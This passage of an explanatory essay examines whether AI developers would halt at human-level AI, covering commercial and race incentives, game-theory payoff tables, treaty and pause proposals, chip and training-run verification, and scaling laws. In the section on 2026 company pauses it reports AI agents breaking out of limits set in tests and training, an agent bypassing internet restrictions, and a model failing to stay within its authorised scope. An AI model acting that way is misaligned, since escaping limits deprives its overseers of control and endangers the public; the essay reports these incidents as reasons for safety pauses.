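Google DeepMind and Anthropic have committed themselves less clearly. Genewein and colleagues study how ASI might come about, but their report doesn't commit Google DeepMind to building it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). That rules out stopping for now, but it isn't a promise to build superintelligence.

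### Is superintelligence a sales story?

Some critics think the companies talk about superintelligence mainly to attract money and staff. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Milmo and Kerr (*‘It’s missing something’*) that the rush to claim it "reflects more about competitive positioning than actual technical breakthroughs". The technology analyst Benedict Evans compared the companies to an Apollo programme run by people who don't know how gravity works or how far away the Moon is, but hope a bigger rocket will get them there.

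There is some evidence for the charge. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interprets Microsoft's new team as an attempt to catch up in an expensive race, and Suleyman's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Even calls for caution can serve a company's interests, because they imply that its product is extremely powerful. William May, who runs certification programmes for risk managers, points out in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* that companies may also be tempted to use safety standards to slow their competitors.

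This is a good reason to discount the forecasts but a weaker reason to doubt the aims, because a company that attracts billions of dollars and hundreds of researchers by promising superintelligence has the means to attempt it and would disappoint its investors and researchers if it stopped. Bader also said that AI was "nowhere near" superintelligence, but that was in August 2025, before most of the progress in mathematics. Aims can change, though. In less than two years, OpenAI went from announcing that it was aiming for superintelligence to asking for limits on it, so developers' incentives are probably a better guide to what they will do than the wording of their aims.

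### No clear moment to stop

Developers might pass the human level without noticing. This argument has three premises:

- AI ability is uneven, so the first system to match people across most tasks will already be far ahead of them at many.
- Developers improve their systems in small steps, and nothing marks the step that reaches AGI.
- A company won't stop improving a product without a clear signal that it should.

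The uneven abilities of current models and the disagreements over where AGI begins support the first two premises. A developer that wanted nothing above human level would have to remove some of its system's abilities, or stop years before anyone called the system AGI.

Time quotes Altman's guess that AGI will matter much less than people think and that "a long continuation" will lead from there to superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he describes how people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay written as a dialogue, argues that developers are trying to build very capable AI, so succeeding will make them more excited about further progress.

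The argument's weak premise is that stopping requires a clear signal. Nothing about a road changes at 70 miles an hour, but a speed limit of 70 still works if someone measures speeds and fines people. A limit on AI could be equally arbitrary. The argument does show that developers are unlikely to stop at the human level by default, since somebody would first have to choose a limit and defend it.

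### Making a system cheaper also makes a better one possible

A developer that left its human-level system as it is and only made it cheaper would still move closer to a better one. This argument requires that cheaper and better systems depend on largely the same inputs, namely chips and efficient software, and that developers would keep paying for those inputs just to cut costs. The second premise seems safe, because almost any business wants lower costs.

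Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI task by at least a factor of four each year, even if nobody spends more on chips. If that continued, a task that needs $1 billion of computation today would become affordable surprisingly quickly:

| Years from now | Cost of the same task |
|---|---|
| 6 | about $240,000 |
| 8 | about $15,000 |
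| 10 | just under $1,000 |

The prices customers pay for a given level of test performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of five to ten a year on one estimate and 13 on another, partly because suppliers compete.

After three years at the slower rate, costs would have fallen by a factor of 4³ = 64. The developer could pass the whole saving on to its customers, or it could keep the original budget and either run 64 copies of the system or let one copy use 64 times as much compute on each problem. That extra test-time compute could give the developer a stronger system without training a new model, at least where answers can be checked.

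Cutting costs doesn't necessarily improve a system. Compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware does little to make it smarter, and a developer might use all its spare computing power to serve more customers. The argument shows that a developer that stopped would find it easier every year to start again, so one decision to stop wouldn't be enough. It doesn't explain why a developer would want to continue.

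### Investors and falling prices

Developers might continue past human-level AI to make money. The argument is that they have invested more than their present products can repay and that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so they have to keep selling something better.

Milmo and Kerr reported in August 2025 that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would spend nearly $400 billion on AI that year. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was then about $13 billion. The four companies have large businesses besides AI, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much future revenue investors were counting on. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital".

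Newer companies depend even more on future products. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups founded over two years, which raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence alone had raised $8 billion from investors who are paying for what it might build.

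Prices fall because developers don't keep their leads for long. Aaron Rosenberg, a venture capitalist who used to work at Google DeepMind, told Milmo and Kerr that everyone else quickly adopts any innovation at the frontier. If the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold in a year, a company that sells only that ability must sell ten times as much to keep its revenue level. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, which customers can buy from any of several suppliers. The tasks that still needed people would then slow everything else down, and customers would pay well for a system that could do them.

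However, cheap human-level labour might be a better business than superintelligence. To process claims, an insurer needs a reliable, inexpensive worker, who doesn't have to be brilliant. Sales could grow more than tenfold if the price fell tenfold, and a developer that stopped training ever larger models would save a great deal of money. This could suit a company like Microsoft, with millions of existing customers, much better than a start-up whose value depends on having the best model. But a rival that keeps improving its system can take the most profitable work, leaving the company that stopped to sell a commodity.

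Costs could also outrun returns. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation costs ten times as much as the last but brings in only twice as much revenue:

| Generation | Cost | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 3 | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |

Cost could stop development if, for example, the first generation of systems is very profitable, the second breaks even, and no sensible investor would pay for the third. Genewein and colleagues think that cost could become a major bottleneck if progress depends only on scale, but a minor one if most of it comes from better algorithms. Either way, there is no reason for the money to run out exactly at the human level rather than earlier or much later.

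A rational investor considers only what the next dollar will earn, so past spending is not in itself a reason to spend more. Developers can also resist investors to some extent. Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, citing safety, and said the company felt no pressure to do so. But postponing a share sale is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up on better models. The commercial argument seems right for start-ups that have promised superintelligence, but much less certain for large companies that could make money from what they already have.

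### Fear of being overtaken

A developer that wants to stop might still go on because it expects others to. This argument holds only if someone else is able to continue, falling behind would harm the developer, and the developer doubts that its rivals would stop too.

Developers themselves describe pressure from rivals. Suleyman rejects talk of a race to AGI, but in the same essay he acknowledges "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem, in which people building less safe systems may be able to move faster. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its pause in September 2026 had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. In October, Altman told employees about three possible endgames for AI. In one of them, according to the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames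 for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. A developer who thinks that is possible has a strong reason to stay ahead of its rivals.

Outsiders make the same case more bluntly. Pavan Kushwaha, who runs a cybersecurity company, told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that if one player pauses, another will continue and may create even greater risk. He and several others in the article sell technology, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it doesn't depend on trusting them.

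The same pressure may apply to countries. Genewein and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe's idea that states tend to survive and expand if they adopt technologies that increase their wealth and military power, and lose influence if they refuse them. This pressure could exist even if no government wanted a race. *People will try to make ASI* predicts that signs of danger would increase it, because each side would conclude that it had to build ASI before somebody less responsible did.

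But rivalry pushes developers past the human level only if they believe the more capable system will win, and it doesn't always. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the most important factor in the contest with China was whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If he is right, a country could win by selling reliable, affordable, human-level systems everywhere. Smith's company would profit from such a policy, but his point is reasonable.

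### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this kind of argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

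Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can win by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It will accept defeat as long as

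*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that limit is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe. So the danger is greatest when the race is close and enmity is high. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can giving the teams more information about each other's capabilities.

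The model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the entire outcome and that nobody can leave the race. It explains why competitors would neglect safety but not why they would compete.

### When stopping is the better choice

A simpler game includes the choice to stop. Two developers, A and B, each have a human-level system and separately decide whether to stop there or continue. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

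| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| **A continues** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B stops, A gets 10 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping. So A should continue whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. They end up with 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of how sensible individual choices can produce a bad joint result.

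Now suppose both developers come to believe that continuing could cause a disaster that would harm them too. The payoff for continuing alone falls from 10 to 5, and the payoff when both continue falls from 3 to 0.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by stopping, whatever B does, since 6 is more than 5 and 1 is more than 0. The developers are as selfish as before and trust each other no more. Only their view of how dangerous it is to go on has changed.

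In an intermediate case, continuing is worth 5 to a developer that does it alone but only 2 to each if both continue. A should then stop if B stops, because A gets 6 when both stop, and continue if B continues, because stopping alone would leave A with 1. Each would be willing to stop if it could be sure the other would too.

The game in which stopping is always the better choice gives a developer that stops a payoff of 1 even when its rival goes on. That payoff is generous, because a disaster could also hit the developer that stopped. Stopping alone helps only if it makes the disaster less likely. In the race model, it might, since a developer with no close rival can be more careful. But a developer has little reason to stop first if it expects its rival to be just as reckless either way.

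Beliefs about how bad a disaster would be matter as much as beliefs about how likely it is. If the original game also includes a 10% chance of disaster for a developer that continues alone, and a disaster counts as 0, continuing is still worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, compared with 6 for stopping. Stopping is better only if a disaster counts as worse than −30. Someone thinking about human extinction would probably put it far lower than that, but someone mainly worried about the company's position might not.

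By September 2026 the heads of three rival companies, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, all saw a need to slow down, according to The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’* (2026). Altman called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable". But none of them offered to stop alone. OpenAI instead proposed shared standards, partly so that more cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains. This is roughly what we would expect from developers in the in-between game, who would hold back if they were confident that the others would too.

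## Could a halt at human level be agreed and kept?

If developers are willing to stop as long as their rivals do too, they need an agreement on where to stop and a way to detect cheating. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several such agreements, but most would not set the stopping point at human level.

### What the proposals would forbid

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans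 at most cognitive tasks".

The prohibition would allow a human-level system, but the line it draws is odd because AI's abilities are uneven. A system that beat every human at 51 of 100 cognitive tasks and failed at the other 49 would count as superintelligent, although it would fall well short of the median standard for AGI. The statement also includes no plan for enforcing the prohibition. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

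Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed two versions of a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system that used more than an agreed amount of computation. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) would ban superintelligence itself. The United States would prohibit it at home and then recruit other countries, which would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. The 2023 version would be easier to check, because inspectors can measure computation much more easily than intelligence.

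In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes preventing the development of both full AGI and superintelligence. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of top experts. Governments would cap the computation that goes into a model at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and limit how fast it runs. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and their executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Companies could still sell a general assistant that does little without instructions, or a superhuman system for one branch of medicine.

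The strictest proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Researchers estimate that GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit.

Other researchers would let developers reach roughly human level, stop there, and use the new systems for safety research before going further.

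| Proposal | What it forbids | Could a developer build a human-level system? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that beats all humans at most cognitive tasks, until both conditions hold | Yes, unless it is superhuman at too many tasks |
| Miotti's 2026 treaty | superintelligence | Yes |
| Aguirre's gates | superintelligence and full AGI | Only if it is limited in autonomy, generality or intelligence |
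| MIRI's draft treaty | superintelligence, and large training runs | Not by present methods |
| Pause at human level | further progress, for a time | Yes |

### Stop now, or at human level?

People who would rather pause later argue that safety researchers would then have better AI to work with. Some also think the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, so it would be foolish to pause while models aren't yet dangerous. If an early pause seemed pointless, people might refuse to accept another.

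Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, answers that nobody can stop an industry exactly when they choose, so it would continue into danger while governments organised the pause. She also expects a first pause to make a second one easier, because governments would already have the machinery and people who now think technological progress is unstoppable would have seen it stopped.

Readers who commented on her essay were less sure about this. One pointed to the Covid pandemic, which left scientists better prepared for the next pandemic but may have made the public less willing to accept restrictions. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. That seems fair, since a pause that let China catch up, or that did little to reduce risk, would weaken support for another. Grace's point about timing is harder to answer. Companies can stop quickly if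 a government orders them to, but a commenter who listed the steps to an international pause, from building political support to negotiating, expected governments to agree on a start date two years after the talks.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives four reasons why waiting would make the job harder:

- A system that can do most jobs as well as skilled people is worth a great deal of money, so industry would lobby harder against stopping.
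- AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research on more capable AI, and probably by more, because progress in capability is easier to measure.
- A company that plans to spend its lead on safety at the last minute will find reasons to carry on when the time comes.
- Human-level AI could change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer work.

The second reason matters most for enforcement. Inspectors have only a few places to watch if an AI research project needs a large team of experts, but far more if one person in a garage can do it with the help of a human-level model. People who want to wait could reply that a treaty would forbid the systems from doing capability research and let them help only with safety. But this reply works only if inspectors can tell what the systems are doing.

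Dickens also gives a reason why a later pause might be easier. The public already dislikes AI, and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs. That could create enough political pressure to outweigh the financial incentive to continue. In practice, a pause "as soon as possible" and a pause at human level may come at the same time because, as he points out, AI might already be at human level by the time governments are ready to act.

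### How long would waiting be worth it?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues in detail for moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

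His simplest calculation counts only the expected years of life of people who are alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, then it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

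Safety research can lower the risk, so Bostrom also asks when to launch. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, while 2.5% of people die of other causes each year.

| Years of waiting | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Chance of surviving until the launch | Chance of living to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 97.5% | 81.9% |
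| 3 | 10.2% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 88.1% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |

People who only want to maximise their own chance of benefiting would do best to wait about three years. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best wait is also usually less than a decade, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

Bostrom puts the pause after AGI because he expects safety research to go fastest then. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope the results carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it as an assistant. He assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after AGI lasts between a few months and a few years.

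The disaster column in the table keeps falling after the third year, so anyone who gives much weight to future generations, who will never exist if humanity dies out, would wait much longer. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations out. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that it omits other factors that matter to the overall choice. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is not reassured. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

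The expected burst of safety progress after AGI is also an assumption, and nobody can measure it yet. Bostrom's pause only delays full deployment, whereas a halt at human level would also have to stop developers from making the system more capable while they waited.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come so early that people think it was pointless. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden, dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. All but the first of these risks apply at least as much to a pause at human level, when AI would be worth more to anyone who cheated.

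### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The promise therefore no longer covers close races, which are the most dangerous kind in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

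By June, Anthropic wanted companies to be able to stop together. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the company's view that it would be "good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause". Anthropic promised to work on ways for developers to verify that others had slowed or paused.

Transformer had headlined its report on the February change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but that was premature. In the summer and autumn, after AI agents broke out of the limits set for them in tests and training, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work:

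- **OpenAI, August.** The company paused reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.
- **Anthropic, summer.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.
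- **OpenAI, September.** OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no end date and said that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.
- **GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI shelved the public release it had planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

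OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. That suggests the September pause ended within about two months, although the company could have done some of the training earlier.

These pauses show that developers will sometimes give up time and money for safety, even when no law requires it. They are poor evidence that developers would stop at human level. Both companies paused to fix particular faults in their safeguards and meant to carry on afterwards, and when they said how long a pause lasted, it was only weeks. A halt at human level would have to continue even when the model behaved well and the safeguards seemed to work.

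### What rivals and governments have agreed

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match this commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay of a model.

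The only step that brought firm promises was therefore the one a company can take alone. Evaluators may spot danger sooner, but they don't slow a company down unless someone acts on what they find.

The American government has shown that it can act quickly. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. As Miotti describes, this forced Anthropic to disable both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos. Some commenters on Grace's essay took this as evidence that Washington could stop the big laboratories quickly in an emergency. One of them objected that pausing public use without pausing development is "in many ways worse than useless". Such a pause gives outsiders less chance to examine the systems, while the company can go on improving them.

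President Trump has refused to slow development. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but does not limit what the companies build. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

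Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported.

MIRI's suggested path to its treaty also starts with small steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs, and test verification methods before agreeing on binding limits. The new channel resembles one of the early steps, but the later ones require both governments to want a limit, and Trump has said he doesn't.

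### Chips

A government that wanted to halt AI development would probably start with the chips, because they are the easiest part to count. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

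MIRI's treaty would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16. Running flat out, they would reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10^24 in

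10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

A hidden cluster of 160 chips would need only ten weeks.

Aguirre would build some of the checks into the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. An inspector could send the chip a signal and time the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit cluster size, or to stop working unless someone regularly renewed their licence. Many phones already contain similar security features. Such controls would be harder to apply to the millions of chips that companies have already installed, at least where the hardware lacks these features.

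### Training runs

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report its code, its data and the amount of computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and an international body could monitor it and pause it.

The hard part of verifying a halt is checking that computers supposedly not used for training really aren't. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verification is difficult, especially telling harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model spends much of the training producing answers, as it does when serving customers. One remedy in MIRI's treaty is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need very fast connections.

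A halt at human level would make the inspectors' job even harder. Companies would be running human-level systems for ordinary customers on enormous numbers of chips, and a few of those systems could be doing forbidden research. From outside, an AI agent improving a training program might look much like one fixing an accounting program. Inspectors could read the agents' records, but companies and governments would have good reasons to keep many of them secret. An earlier halt would have the same problem on a smaller scale, with less capable agents.

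### Software progress

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as software improves. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what used to take 9 × 10^24, which is close to the scale of GPT-4. After five years it achieves what used to take 243 times as much. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the software from improving.

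MIRI's proposed treaty would let officials lower the limits, and would restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment a scientist produced it. The treaty would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections to catch violations.

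A ban on research into new training methods looks like the weakest part of any halt. A new method may be a page of mathematics, and researchers can work on it with far less equipment than they need to build a frontier model. Much of the work is also hard to separate from permitted research on making AI cheaper or safer. But a ban could slow progress without catching everyone. If researchers couldn't publish their ideas, test them on large clusters or work for a company that wanted them, most would presumably do something else.

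Miotti fears that within a few years superintelligence could take so few resources to build that nobody could monitor it. Aguirre also expects limits on computation to become harder to maintain. Both think a treaty would gain time. Under MIRI's plan, members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but would have to cooperate while the others made sure it had not kept the means to build superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept that condition unless its leaders are already very frightened of what the other might build.

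### Measures short of a halt

Chan and colleagues propose steps that governments could take without first agreeing to a halt. They focus on AI systems that do AI research, because they fear that progress could speed up too quickly for ordinary lawmaking to keep up.

Under one proposal, companies would first have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving systems they use internally. Most existing rules don't properly cover internal use, although a company may use its most capable system this way for months before the public sees it. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside a company, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations.

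Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. The second option would not require a definition of human level, but officials would need a trustworthy measure of capability, and existing measures cover only part of what matters. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres without shutting down everything else.

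To reduce the risk of war, some researchers recommend that countries share information about incidents, fund research on verification, and run war games to learn how leaders might react to a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They want governments to make emergency plans now, since there may be no time later. They also warn that governments could abuse emergency powers, for example by slowing every company except one they favoured.

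## By what routes could human-level systems become superintelligent?

If nobody enforces a halt, developers with a human-level system still need a way to improve on it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, bigger models and more data.
- **New methods.** Researchers add something to the transformer or replace it.
- **Collectives.** Many human-level systems work together and do what none of them could do alone.
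- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. This could speed up the other three routes.

Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one helps the others. For instance, cheaper computation lets them afford larger collectives as well as larger models.

### What scaling laws predict

Researchers find a scaling law by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curve usually predicts the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a bad surprise. In a well-known version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the average loss *L* falls with the computation *C* that goes into training:

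*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

The exponent is tiny, so even small improvements require much more computation. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that this is "a pretty bad scaling relationship". He said developers have already achieved one such halving, and the next would require another millionfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each halving takes six years.

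Scaling laws also help developers divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed an earlier model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text. Developers who want to scale efficiently therefore need more data as well as bigger models, so the data wall is an obstacle for them.

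Scaling laws don't predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. Three years of tenfold annual growth in compute would cut the loss by about 30%. In roughly the three years after GPT-4, METR's time horizon rose about 270-fold, and nobody could have worked out that rise from the predicted fall in loss. Much of the rise came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which the 2020 law doesn't cover.

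Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow, though this can be because the scoring makes steady improvement look like a leap. If a test counts only fully correct answers, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time.

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning scales even worse than pretraining. He estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more of it to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. He also thinks it mainly helps models use longer answers, so a better model would cost more each time it is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. Both could be right, because a newly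 superhuman result might be very expensive at first and cheap a few years later.

### How far the growth in computing could go

The tenfold estimate depends on spending growing 2.5-fold each year, which looks like the first of its three factors to become unsustainable. At that rate, the nearly $400 billion that four big technology companies were set to spend on AI in 2025 would become $39 trillion in 2030 and $98 trillion in 2031, approaching the world's current annual output.

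Even if spending stayed level, better hardware and algorithms would multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to four for their cautious case.

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4 times | 64 times | about 1 million times |
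| Hardware only | 1.5 times | about 3 times | about 58 times |

In the top row, for each copy of an AI system that developers run today, they could run more copies than there are people. Even for the middle row, Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could afford the most impressive projects of 2026, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, or finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They call this "cognitive industrialization", and it would require no system better than today's. More advanced systems might need much more computation per task, which would use up some of the savings.

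It is less clear that more computation would make a single system much smarter. On one argument, intelligence is a kind of search, so more computation gives better answers by allowing more search. But blind search quickly becomes impractical. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so each extra move of lookahead multiplies the work by about 35, and a thousand times more computing power lets a program search only about two moves further. Strong chess programs search selectively, concentrating on the most promising moves. Genewein and colleagues conclude that in practice an individual system needs better methods as well as more computation.

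### Aschenbrenner's forecast

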